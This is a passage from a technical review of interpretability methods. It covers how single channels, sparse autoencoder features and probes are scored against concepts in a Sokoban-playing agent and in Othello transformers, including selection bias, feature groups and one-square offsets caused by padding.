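The buckets have perfect recall, but their groups produce nearly one false alarm for every hit, even though each member has a precision of at least 0.8. This happens when members fire on the same positive cases but on different negative ones. For example, ten features that all fire on the same eight positive cases, plus two negative cases each, have a precision of 0.8 individually. If no two features fire on the same negative case, the group has 8 hits and 20 false alarms, a precision of 0.29. The recall curve doesn't show this, so group precision has to appear next to it. Tan and colleagues also note that joining features with "or" can hide redundancy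 among them.

Klotz and colleagues instead choose the features in a group one at a time. Their procedure first picks the feature with the highest F-beta score on all the positive cases. It then sets aside the positive cases that this feature covers, picks the best feature for the rest, and repeats. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves the F1 of the whole group, or when the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

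The four Sokoban units show why they prefer β = 0.5, which favours precision, for choosing members. With ordinary F1, the procedure picks A first for "target". If C misses the same two free targets as A, no other unit covers them and the procedure stops at an F1 of 0.72. With F0.5, C scores 0.69, D 0.67 and A 0.64, so the procedure starts with C, adds D, and reaches 0.83.

On real data, Klotz and colleagues matched SAE features to 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. Groups scored higher than single features for every type of SAE they tried, but joining the individually best features worked badly. In one SAE with 2,048 features, trained on the everyday photographs, joining the top ten scored 0.16 above an untrained SAE, whereas the step-by-step procedure scored 0.40 above it. Large groups are harder to interpret, though. When Klotz and colleagues allowed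 up to 20 members, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer. They suspect the SAE had not properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

### Testing a match by changing one attribute

A matched unit may respond to something that only accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a feature whose best match was "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all about tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. To detect such cases, they made pairs of artificial images with an image-editing model. After checking, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images with one attribute changed and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed.

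If a match is right, the group for an added attribute should switch on and the group for a removed one should switch off. For each pair, let $\delta_{\text{add}}$ be the change in the added attribute's group and $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ the change in the removed attribute's group, counting on as 1 and off as 0. The score is the average of $\delta_{\text{add}} - \delta_{\text{rem}}$. Nothing is added in the scenes, so the first term is set to zero for them. The score was close to zero for an untrained SAE.

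A higher F1 did not always bring a better response to edited pictures. For top-k SAEs trained on embeddings of the bird pictures from the image model CLIP, F1 relative to an untrained SAE rose with size up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The responses were also imperfectly selective, as groups for unedited attributes still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

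In a game, a program can run this test without an image editor by moving one target, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the matched unit's activation follows the target.

### Intersections

An intersection fires only when all its members fire, so it can remove false alarms but cannot add hits. In the Sokoban example, A's false alarms for "box" are free targets and B's are empty squares, so the two never coincide. "A and B" fires on 15 of the 20 boxes and nowhere else, which gives an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for the units alone.

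Zhang and colleagues give a geometric reason why SAE features may need combining in this way. A ReLU feature is on wherever a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a cut-off, so it covers one side of a flat boundary. One boundary can separate a cluster at the edge of the data, but a cluster surrounded by others needs several. For one surrounded cluster in two dimensions, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, and an intersection of seven reached 0.887.

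On real images and text, the gains from combining features varied. An intersection of five ReLU features raised the F1 for images of tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. Three features raised the F1 for sentences from one-star reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. Of the 15 concepts, 13 reached their best ReLU score with several features. Across both ReLU and top-k SAEs, however, 12 of the 15 did best with a single top-k feature. In a top-k SAE, competition from other features can switch a feature off, so the region where it is active may already have boundaries on several sides. Whether a concept needs a group of features therefore depends on the SAE as well as the concept.

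### Building a description for each unit

All the rules so far choose from a fixed list of concepts, but a researcher can also start from a unit and construct a concept that fits it. Zhang (2026) did this in a separate master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, for a six-layer transformer trained on random Othello games on a 6×6 board. The units were features of SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

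For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the feature fires. The questions came from a list of about 700 properties, such as who holds a square, which discs have just flipped and which moves came before. Zhang tried trees up to ten questions deep and kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the best one if none reached that score. One feature in the first transcoder fires exactly when neither of two particular squares has been played. A feature in the second transcoder fires mostly when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves.

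The table gives the share of features whose tree exceeded an F1 of 0.99 or 0.90.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

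Zhang concludes that features become harder to describe in deeper layers, but the fall from 58.1% to 1.8% depends heavily on the strict cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.90, the transcoder share falls to 48.7% in the fourth layer and then recovers to 70.8% in the last. Many of the last layer's trees are too deep and complicated for a person to understand, so a good fit there does not provide a readable rule.

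The sampling also makes the scores look high. Zhang used equal numbers of positions where a feature fires and where it doesn't. On such a sample, a tree that misclassifies 1% of each kind has an F1 of 0.99. In the first transcoder, 543 features fire at least once and an average of 13.6 are on at a time, so the average feature fires at 2.5% of positions. At that rate, the same tree would have an F1 of 0.83.

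Zhang also tried random forests of 100 trees to test whether a single tree was too simple. For 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of SAE features, neither method scored above 0.90. Zhang attributes these failures mainly to properties missing from the list, which a more powerful classifier could not supply.

### How searching inflates a score

Every matching rule selects for high scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by chance. This effect is easiest to calculate for units that fire at random.

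Suppose a concept is present in $m = \pi n$ of $n$ independent cases, and each unit fires in $m$ cases chosen at random. Because a unit fires as many times as there are positive cases, its F1 is $TP/m$, where $TP$ is its number of true positives. On average a unit gets $m\pi$ true positives, so its mean F1 is $\pi$. The variance of $TP$ is about $m\pi(1-\pi)^2$. Taking the square root and dividing by $m$ gives a standard deviation for F1 of about $(1-\pi)/\sqrt{n}$.

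The largest of $N$ independent, normally distributed scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, so

$$\text{best } F_1 \approx \pi + (1-\pi)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}.$$

The second term is the contribution of luck. It grows slowly with the number of units, shrinks with more cases, and is larger for rarer concepts. When a concept is so rare that most units get no hits at all, the normal approximation fails and understates the problem. The exact chance that at least one of $N$ units gets $t$ or more hits is

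$$1 - (1 - p_t)^N,$$

where $p_t$ is the chance for one unit. With 1,000 cases, this gives the following average scores:

| Base rate | Positive cases | One unit | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

In the last row, one chance hit is enough for an F1 of 0.5, and about 40 of the 10,000 units get one. Comparing raw best scores would make the rarest concept look better represented than one fifty times as common.

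Trying several thresholds and both signs for each unit enlarges the search. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, scores each SAE feature by its best result over nine thresholds. Trying nine thresholds on 96 channels, and counting either high or low values as firing, makes 1,728 attempts per concept. Many of these attempts overlap, so they inflate the best score less than 1,728 independent units would, but more than 96 would. Searching over offsets multiplies the number of attempts again.

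A minimum precision alone can let through features that match a concept only by chance. A feature that fires once in the sample, on a positive case, has a precision of 1. With a base rate of 25%, a quarter of features that fire once at random would qualify, and joining them with "or" would raise recall on that sample even though they are unrelated to the concept. Requiring a minimum number of firings helps to exclude them.

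### Selecting on one set and reporting on another

The main remedy is to split the data. The researcher uses the first part to choose the unit or group, the threshold, the sign and any offset, and the second part only to calculate the reported score. If a unit was chosen because it scored well by luck on the first part, its score on the second will tend to fall toward its true level.

The unit for each concept has to be selected after the data is split. *Model validation in machine learning* warns that choosing features on all the data before splitting it can create severe bias.

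The split also has to keep related cases together, so each level or game should fall entirely on one side. Otherwise a unit that happened to match one level's layout would score well on both sides.

The problem can easily recur at a later stage. Zhang's thesis uses the same validation F1 to choose a tree's depth and to report its quality. The inflation is probably modest because there are at most ten depths to choose from, but it may be larger for the features that had only a few dozen firing examples. Zhang and colleagues chose features on training data and reported test scores, but for their artificial clusters they show the best of ten training runs. Showing the best run suits their question of what an SAE can represent, but a typical run would score lower. They report the averages separately and find that the random starting point can make a large difference, even for the best single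 feature.

Held-out scores for rare concepts are still imprecise. If the held-out part contains five positive cases, one hit more or less changes recall by 0.2. Only more data can fix this, and in a game more data is easy to generate.

A second check is to shuffle the labels so that they no longer correspond to the activations, repeat the entire search, and record the best score. Doing this many times gives a baseline for the scores the search can reach when no unit tracks the concept. Sokoban targets never lie on the outer wall, so a unit that fires anywhere inside the wall has a small advantage over one that fires at random. Swapping whole label boards between levels preserves this pattern, whereas shuffling individual squares would destroy it and make the baseline too low.

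Comparison with a random SAE shows how much the SAE's training contributed to a match. Even a random direction can correlate with a concept present in the network's activations. Klotz and colleagues found that the F1 of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter comparison on language models. They trained SAEs with the encoder fixed at random values, with the feature directions fixed at random values, or with the directions kept close to random values. On a test of how well individual features match known concepts, these restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and fully trained ones 0.72. A match can therefore hold up on new data and beat shuffled labels by a wide margin even when fully training the SAE added very little to it.

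## Channels, sparse autoencoder features and probes compared in a Sokoban agent

An SAE should also do better than the raw activations it takes as input. If a single channel matches a concept as well as the best SAE feature does, finding that concept doesn't require an SAE. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues scored channels, SAE features and probes on the same concepts in their Sokoban agent. Single channels matched the agent's next action better than SAE features did, and probes that combined all the channels did only slightly better than single channels.

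### Choosing the units and concepts

The researchers trained separate SAEs for each of the agent's three layers. They tried four values of k (4, 8, 12 and 16), five learning rates and three code lengths, from 512 to 2,048 features. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations, and chose among these by visually inspecting each feature's activations on the board. The published scores come from an SAE with k = 8 on the last layer.

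The researchers tested seven concepts that they had recognised in this SAE. Three concern objects: targets, unsolved objects (boxes off target and targets without a box) and solved targets. The other four are the agent's possible next actions: up, down, left and right. For each concept, they scored one SAE feature and one channel. For the actions, they also scored a probe, which reads all the last layer's channels at one square.

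For the next action, every square on the board has the same label. If the agent is about to move up, "up" is true on all 100 squares, including walls. This matches how the network chooses a move. In the last layer, four channels (one per direction) mark the coming move at the agent's square. The network copies the highest value in each to every square of another channel, which feeds the output stage. The comparison uses the four channels that hold these copies.

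Since the agent makes exactly one of four moves at each step, the four base rates average 25%. A unit that always fires would therefore have an average F1 of at most 40%.

### Scores for the next action

The scores are percentages, and the values marked ≈ follow from the others.

| Next action | Precision: channel | SAE feature | Probe | Recall: channel | SAE feature | Probe | F1: channel | SAE feature | Probe |
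|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 95.7 | 93.9 | ≈97.5 | ≈88 | 76.2 | 86.5 | ≈91.7 | 84.1 | ≈91.7 |
| Down | 98.4 | 98.0 | ≈97.5 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 86.9 | ≈88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Left | 85.5 | 96.1 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 63.2 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Right | 97.0 | 94.6 | 97.6 | 86.9 | 78.5 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Average | ≈94 | ≈96 | ≈94 | ≈85 | ≈74 | ≈87 | 89.3 | 83.4 | 90.2 |

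The SAE features score an average of 5.9 points lower on F1 than the channels, with gaps from about 1 point for "down" to 9 for "left". They score lower because their recall is about 11 points lower, while their average precision is slightly higher. When the SAE feature for "left" fires, the agent nearly always moves left, but the feature is off in more than a third of the cases where it should be on. The channel for "left" misses only 15% of these cases but has many more false positives.

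For "left", it's therefore unclear whether the SAE feature is worse or just stricter. A higher threshold on the channel would also raise its precision and lower its recall. If false alarms mattered more than misses, the order would reverse, with an F0.5 of 87.0 for the SAE feature and 85.3 for the channel. For the other three actions, the channel has both higher precision and higher recall, so no weighting of the two would put the SAE feature ahead at these thresholds.

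The probes give only a rough ceiling for what a linear combination of channels can achieve at one square, because the researchers fitted them with logistic regression, which does not maximize F1 directly. Taufeeque and colleagues infer from the similar scores that combining channels brings no improvement. That holds to within about half a point for "up", "left" and "right", but for "down" the probe gains about 3 points, almost entirely in recall, so other channels must hold some information about that move. The SAE received the same 32 values as the probes, so missing input information can't explain its lower scores.

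The researchers also used these probes to replace the network's output stage, which has about 0.8 million parameters. The replacement is a readout with 135 parameters that pools the probes' outputs over the board. It predicted the original network's move 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The original output stage only accepts 10×10 boards, but the readout works on any size. With the readout, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer than ten squares in both dimensions.

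### Why the SAE features miss cases

The top-k rule may cause some of the misses. A channel keeps its value regardless of the other channels, but an SAE feature drops to zero whenever eight others at the same square are larger. To get full recall, the feature for "left" would have to be among the top eight on all 100 squares, where it competes with features for things like targets, boxes and planned paths. If so, misses should be more common on squares where several other features are strong, and recall should be higher in the SAEs with k = 12 or 16.

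An SAE with hundreds of features may split "left" among several of them, such as one for pushing a box left and one for walking left. Each would have high precision and low recall, like the feature in the table, and joining them with "or" would recover much of the lost recall. The published scores cover only single features, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

The 90% requirement also allows an SAE to lose some information. If all 32 channels had the same variance, each would account for about 3% of the total, so an SAE could lose three channels entirely and still meet the requirement. Shrinkage is an unlikely explanation because top-k SAEs avoid it.

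Because all the squares share a label, a recall of 63% could come from two very different patterns. The "left" feature might be active on 63 of the 100 squares every time the agent is about to move left, in which case every left move could be detected by looking at the whole board. Or it might be active on every square for 63% of left moves and on no squares for the rest, in which case it would miss 37% of them entirely.

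Averaging the feature over the board and scoring it once per step would distinguish these patterns and avoid counting the same label a hundred times.

### Two concepts in one channel

Channel values in this network run from −1 to 1, and negative values can represent a different concept from positive ones. Channel 7 of the last layer is positive on unsolved objects and negative on solved targets, so Taufeeque and colleagues scored it twice, reversing the sign for solved targets. The SAE, whose active features are almost always positive, uses separate features for these two concepts.

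| Concept | Channel 7: precision | Recall | F1 | SAE feature: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved objects | 94.9 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Solved targets (sign reversed) | 91.6 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.6 |

The SAE features again have lower recall at almost the same precision, though the gaps in F1 are smaller than for most actions. All four F1 scores are further above their baselines than the action scores are. With four boxes and four targets, at most eight of the 100 squares hold an unsolved object, and at most three hold a solved target before the level ends, so a unit that always fires would have an F1 of at most 15% for unsolved objects and 6% for solved targets.

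The two concepts can share a channel because a square never holds an unsolved object and a solved target at once. Counting only high values as firing would reveal the match with unsolved objects but miss the one with solved targets, so a search over channels needs to try both signs.

F1 can also miss a second use of a channel when that use is encoded in negative values. Channel 17 of the same layer detects targets with an F1 of 97.8%, just below the SAE feature's 98.0%, with both scores allowing for a displacement of one square. In their follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues describe this channel as strongly positive on targets and weakly negative on squares that a box will later occupy. With a positive threshold, weakly negative values count as "off", like zero, so the F1 for "target" is the same whether or not the channel also carries information about boxes.

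A channel's meaning can also change between passes. The action scores are for the last of the three passes the network makes before each move. On the first pass, the channel for "left" marks the agent's position instead.

### How far the result goes

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that every interpretable feature they found in the SAE already exists in a single channel, which matches the concept about as well or better. On this evidence, the SAE made the last layer harder to interpret, because it replaced 32 units with at least 512 and the best matches among them were mostly worse.

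Parts of the design favoured the SAE, which makes its lower scores more convincing. The researchers chose it for its interpretable features, took the concepts from it, and had many more features than channels to choose from. The SAE scored lower on six of the seven concepts. Across all seven, it scored 3.8 points lower on average, a smaller gap than for the actions alone.

A more serious weakness is that the paper does not state a firing threshold for channels or SAE features. AlignmentResearch's *Learned Planner*, the code that FAR.AI released with the paper, has a script for evaluating all three kinds of unit, but its instructions don't give a threshold either. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature but less obvious for a channel that can be negative. If the researchers tuned the threshold for channels only, some of the gap would come from the tuning.

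The follow-up reports an area under the ROC curve of about 1 for the action channels, which suggests that a different threshold could raise their F1 scores. The SAE features might also improve with different thresholds, so it is hard to predict how the gap between the two would change. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Trained learned planners*, released the trained network, probes and SAEs, so anyone can rescore both kinds of unit at several thresholds.

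The scores also cover only one hand-picked SAE on one agent. Another SAE from the same search might have scored higher on F1 but had features that looked less tidy on the board. A fairer test would choose the SAE by its F1 on a separate set of levels. Training several SAEs from different random starting points would show how much of the 5.9-point gap is due to chance.

The choice of concepts also limits the conclusion. The output stage relies on the four action channels, so training strongly favored keeping them accurate. An SAE is more useful where several channels share a concept or one channel mixes several, as with the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a square. A probe using 192 values per square from all three layers predicted this direction with an F1 of 86.4%, but the paper has no scores for single channels or SAE features on it.

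The result may also depend on the type of network. In this agent, a channel's value at a square is the product of two numbers, each passed through a nonlinear function separately from the other channels. Mixing the channels before this step would change the output, which somewhat favors keeping concepts in separate channels. The 512 numbers passed between layers in the chess and Othello transformers have no comparable constraint, so single numbers there are less likely to match concepts, and an SAE has more room to improve on them.

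### Labelling the channels directly

After the 2024 results, FAR.AI turned from SAEs and probes to the agent's 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted these channels into groups in a follow-up they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
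| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Next action at the agent | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action everywhere | The next move, on every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Combined path | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| No label | No pattern that the researchers could identify | 21 |

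The four channels labelled as representing the next action everywhere are the ones from the 2024 comparison. Editing these channels changed the agent's move as intended in 99.7% of cases, which supports the label beyond the F1 evidence.

Just over half of the channels are combined or unlabelled, so the groups do not support a general claim that each channel has one meaning. One combined channel is positive where the agent will push a box left and negative where it will push a box right much later. Even channel 17, the accurate target detector, is in the combined group. Neither paper reports whether an SAE separates the concepts in the combined channels.

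Box movement poses a different problem because several channels represent each direction. Six channels mark squares from which the agent will push a box down. Some respond mainly to pushes within about ten steps, others to pushes 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose the agent will first push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The long-term "down" channel is on well before the first push, but the short-term one switches on only after that push. If the concept were "the agent will push a box down from here at some point", a short-term channel would have low recall even if it correctly predicted every push in the next ten steps.

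To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each channel from five properties of the current board and twelve of the agent's future moves. They then repeated the regression with only the five board properties. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations.

| Group | All 17 properties | Current board only |
|---|---|---|
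| Entity | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Box movement | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent movement, including next action | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Combined path | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| No label | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Adding future moves makes a large difference for the movement channels, which supports the claim that they hold plans. Entity channels depend mostly on the current board, as their label suggests. The boundary between labelled and unlabelled channels is less clear. One unlabelled channel has a correlation of 0.68, while a channel that marks the agent's next move up has a correlation of only 0.15. The 21 unlabelled channels may therefore relate to the listed concepts in ways that are hard to see on a board. The researchers regard all these correlations as lower bounds, because a linear model with yes-or-no inputs can't capture gradual changes in a channel.

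Labelling by eye is slow to repeat on other networks, so the researchers also wrote an automatic method. It gives a channel a movement label if the area under the channel's ROC curve for some future movement exceeds 0.95, after trying different offsets and both signs. On the original agent, it correctly labelled all four channels for the next action everywhere and three of the four for the next action at the agent. For box and agent movement, its labels matched the hand-made ones only moderately, with an F1 of 73.7%.

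In four more agents trained from different random starting points, the method found 28 to 36 movement channels each, along with three or four of each kind of next-action channel. This training therefore regularly produces channels that hold plans and next actions. The follow-up did not include training SAEs on the four new agents, so the evidence for the 5.9-point gap still comes only from the original agent.

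## When a unit fires one square away from its concept

The scores so far compare a unit's activation on a square with the label of that same square. Some units in the Sokoban agent consistently fire on a neighbouring square instead. Channel 17 of the last layer, the target detector, is one of them, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues shifted the labels by one row before scoring it and the matching SAE feature. The channel had a precision of 97.8%, a recall of 97.7% and an F1 of 97.8%. The SAE feature had a precision of 97.8%, a recall of 98.1% and an F1 of 98.0%.

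The 2024 paper gives the shift as (1, 0), with rows first and columns second. The follow-up lists the same channel at (−1, 0), apparently with the opposite sign convention. According to its notes, the channel activates one square above the target. The 2024 scores for unsolved objects and solved targets needed no shift.

### What a shift of one square costs

Neither paper gives the channel's score without the shift, but we can estimate it roughly. If a level's four targets lay at random on the 64 inner squares, one target would sit directly above another in about one level in six. A detector that fires one square too high would hit a target only in those levels. Its F1 over many levels would be about 0.04, while a unit that fires on every square of the 10×10 board gets 0.08. Real levels may place targets closer together, which would raise the detector's F1 somewhat.

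The table compares four units on a 100-square board with four targets that are far apart.

| Unit | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 4 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Perfect detector, one square off | 0 | 4 | 4 | 92 | 92% | 0.00 |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 96% | 0.00 |
| Fires on each target and its eight neighbours | 4 | 32 | 0 | 64 | 68% | 0.20 |

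The shifted detector has the same F1 as a unit that never fires, and lower accuracy. It also looks unrelated to targets on measures that don't use a threshold, with an AUROC of 0.48 and a correlation of −0.04. A researcher who picks the unit with the highest F1 will choose the vague unit in the last row, even though the shifted detector gives the exact position of every target once the shift is known.

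Larger objects lose less. Suppose the concept covers a block of $k \times k$ squares and the unit fires on a block of the same size, shifted by one square along a row or column. The blocks share $k(k-1)$ squares, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2k(k-1)}{k^2 + k^2} = \frac{k-1}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{k-1}{k+1},$$

where $J$ is intersection over union. A diagonal shift gives an F1 of $(k-1)^2/k^2$.

| Width of the object, $k$ | F1, straight shift | F1, diagonal shift | IoU, straight shift |
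|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The same arithmetic applies in image segmentation, where a program outlines the objects in a picture, and a small error lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one. An outline shifted sideways by one pixel scores 0.98 for an object 100 pixels wide, but 0.33 for one two pixels wide. A board game is an extreme case because most of its objects are one square wide.

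How much a one-square shift lowers F1 depends on the shape of the marked area as well as its size. If the agent will push a box down through five squares in a row, a channel that marks this path one square too high still covers four of the five and gets an F1 of 0.8, while a channel that marks it one square too far left gets 0. The shift doesn't affect the four channels that show the next action on every square, because their label is the same everywhere.

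### The double penalty

Weather forecasters call this problem the double penalty. A forecast with a storm in the wrong place loses points once for missing the real storm and again for predicting one where there was none (*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, 2025). The same happens in F1, where each shifted firing adds one miss and one false alarm to the denominator.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) works out how the penalty depends on size by treating a weather feature as a wave. If the wave has amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $\ell$ (roughly, how many times it repeats around the globe) and the forecast displaces it by an angle $\Delta\theta$, the mean squared error is

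$$A^2\,[1 - \cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)].$$

For small displacements, this grows with the square of $\ell$. The paper concludes that the penalty for a 50 km error is 1,600 times as large for a thunderstorm system ($\ell = 200$) as for a planetary wave ($\ell = 5$). The exact formula gives a ratio of about 1,300, because 50 km is not a small displacement for the storm.

Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. By the same formula, a displaced wave scores worse than no wave once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) tests for this crossover in artificial forecasts by comparing shifted forecasts with one that predicts no event. A shift seemed to worsen forecasts made up of several predictions less when those predictions varied more in space.

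The double penalty also favors vague predictions. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that if a forecast has correlation $r$ with the observations, its squared error is lowest when its standard deviation is $r$ times theirs. A forecaster who is unsure of a storm's position therefore gets a lower squared error by predicting light rain over a wide area. The vague unit in the table above scores better than the shifted detector for a similar reason.

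### Why a network might store things off-centre

A convolutional network can store information about one square at a neighboring square. A 3×3 kernel computes each output from nine squares of the previous layer, with a separate weight for each. If a channel marks targets one square too high, the next layer can recover their true positions by putting its weight on the square above. This takes no more computation than reading the square itself, so training does little to keep channels aligned with the board.

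In the follow-up, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues describe kernels in the Sokoban agent that extend a planned path from one square to the next. Most of these kernels differ from the ideal pattern, but only by a translation or an extra square or two.

This freedom explains why offsets can exist, but not why they would favour one direction. The follow-up reports an offset for each of the 96 channels:

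| Position of the channel relative to its concept | Channels |
|---|---|
| Same square | 25 |
| One square up | 30 |
| One square left | 18 |
| One square up and one left | 21 |
| Two squares up and one left | 1 |
| One square down | 1 |

Of the 71 displaced channels, 70 are shifted up, left or both. One possible cause is the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image before the three recurrent layers. It consists of two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels, and a kernel with an even width has no central square.

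To keep the board the same size, a 4×4 kernel needs three extra rows and three extra columns of zeros around the edge, which can't be split equally between opposite sides. In the numerical library JAX, the "SAME" padding setting adds one row above the board and two below, and one column to the left and two to the right. The output at row $p$ then depends on rows $p-1$ to $p+2$, whose centre is half a row below $p$. An object's trace in the output is therefore centred half a square above the object, and likewise half a square to its left. Two such layers move the trace one square up and one square left.

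Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Convolution with even-sized kernels and symmetric padding*, observed this drift in image classifiers. In 56-layer networks with 2×2 kernels and the same kind of padding, the activations moved steadily toward the top left corner. When they padded different groups of channels toward different corners, the activations returned to the centre. They warned that in tasks with a label for every pixel, the annotations would be offset from the activations.

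Taufeeque and colleagues built their agent with Flax, which runs on JAX, but neither Sokoban paper states the encoder's padding setting or links the offsets to it. The direction of the offsets supports this explanation, but the encoder alone can't explain their variety. It would move everything one square up and one left, and only 21 channels have exactly that offset. The later 3×3 layers could account for the rest. A good test would be to retrain the agent with the extra padding at the start, which should make the offsets lean down and right if padding is the cause.

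### When the offset belongs to a different concept

The offsets in the follow-up also depend on which movement a channel represents. The table covers the channels for box movement, agent movement and the next action at the agent's square.

| Direction of movement | Channels | Offset along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 | All 7 sit at least one square up |
| Down | 9 | 3 sit one square up, 6 have no vertical offset |
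| Left | 7 | All 7 sit one square left |
| Right | 11 | 1 sits one square left, 10 have no horizontal offset |

If padding were the only cause, channels for "up" and "down" should have similar vertical offsets. The wording of the concept may explain why they differ. The label for a box channel is "a box will be pushed up *from* this square", but a channel that fires one square above that square marks where the box will land. It would have no offset if the label were "a box will be pushed up *onto* this square".

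The channels might represent something between the two squares. A general shift of half a square up and left, plus half a square in the direction of movement, would add up to one square for "up" and "left" and zero for "down" and "right". That is close to the observed pattern, but no one has tested this explanation. Objects that stay in place provide a simpler check. Of the eight channels that mostly mark targets, boxes or the agent, four have no offset and four are shifted up, left or both, so the wording of movement labels can't fully explain the offsets.

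Bush and colleagues compared the two wordings in their own agent. Single-square probes did slightly better on the direction in which a box leaves a square than on the direction in which it arrives. For the agent's own movements, the probes did moderately better on arriving than on leaving. Both gaps are further evidence that concepts one square apart are separate candidates and need separate scores.

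In one documented case, a shift turns one concept into another. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. The follow-up describes a channel for the agent's downward moves that copies a channel for downward box pushes, shifted one square up. A search that allows offsets could label the copy as a slightly misplaced box detector. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs cases where the agent moves down without pushing a box.

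### Searching over offsets

The most direct remedy is to score the unit at several offsets. To find the offsets in the table above, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their regression on 17 properties for all 25 shifts of up to two squares in each direction, and kept the offset with the lowest error for each channel. They then inspected the channels by eye and report that all 96 offsets were correct.

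The informal notes on the channels give different offsets from the regression in about a dozen cases. For one middle-layer channel that marks pushes to the right, the notes give one square left and the regression gives one square up. For another that marks later pushes down, the notes give one square up and the regression gives one square left. A shift along a straight path changes few squares, so offsets in that direction are hard to determine from movement channels. Targets don't have this problem, because a single square either matches or doesn't.

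The regression also assigns one offset to the whole channel. A channel that represents two concepts with different offsets would get a compromise between them, or the offset of whichever concept affects its values more.

Like any other search, this one needs separate data, but the follow-up doesn't mention using any for this step. With only 25 options and many levels, luck probably adds little to the scores. The greater risk is that the unit really does match a neighbouring concept, since that match would hold up on new levels too.

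Printing the score at every offset, as a 5×5 grid, helps with both problems. For an accurate detector of isolated targets, the grid would have one value close to 1, surrounded by values close to 0. A broad patch of moderate values would suggest a vague unit or a concept that covers many squares. The grid also shows the score at zero offset, which the 2024 paper leaves out.

Shifting the labels can move some of them off the board. In the FAR.AI agent's levels, the outer wall leaves at least one square on every side of a target, so a one-square shift keeps all the target labels on the board, but a two-square shift can push some off. Bush and colleagues' agent receives an 8×8 board without the outer wall, so a channel that fires one square too high cannot mark a target in the top row. If targets were equally likely in every row, the channel's recall could not exceed 87.5% even after the correction,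 which would limit its F1 to 0.93.

### Probes that read a patch

A researcher can also train a probe on a patch of squares, so that it learns the offset during training. SAE features and probes that read only one square can't do this because they only combine the channels at that square. If every channel with information about targets fires one square up, they will too. This may be why the SAE feature for targets needed the same shift as channel 17.

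Bush and colleagues trained probes on single squares and on 3×3 patches, which raises the number of weights from 160 to 1,440. Their concepts were the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square and the direction from which it will next step onto a square. Averaging the F1 scores they report for each of the five answers gives these macro F1 scores:

| Input to the probe | Box push: one square | Box push: 3×3 | Agent approach: one square | Agent approach: 3×3 |
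|---|---|---|---|---|
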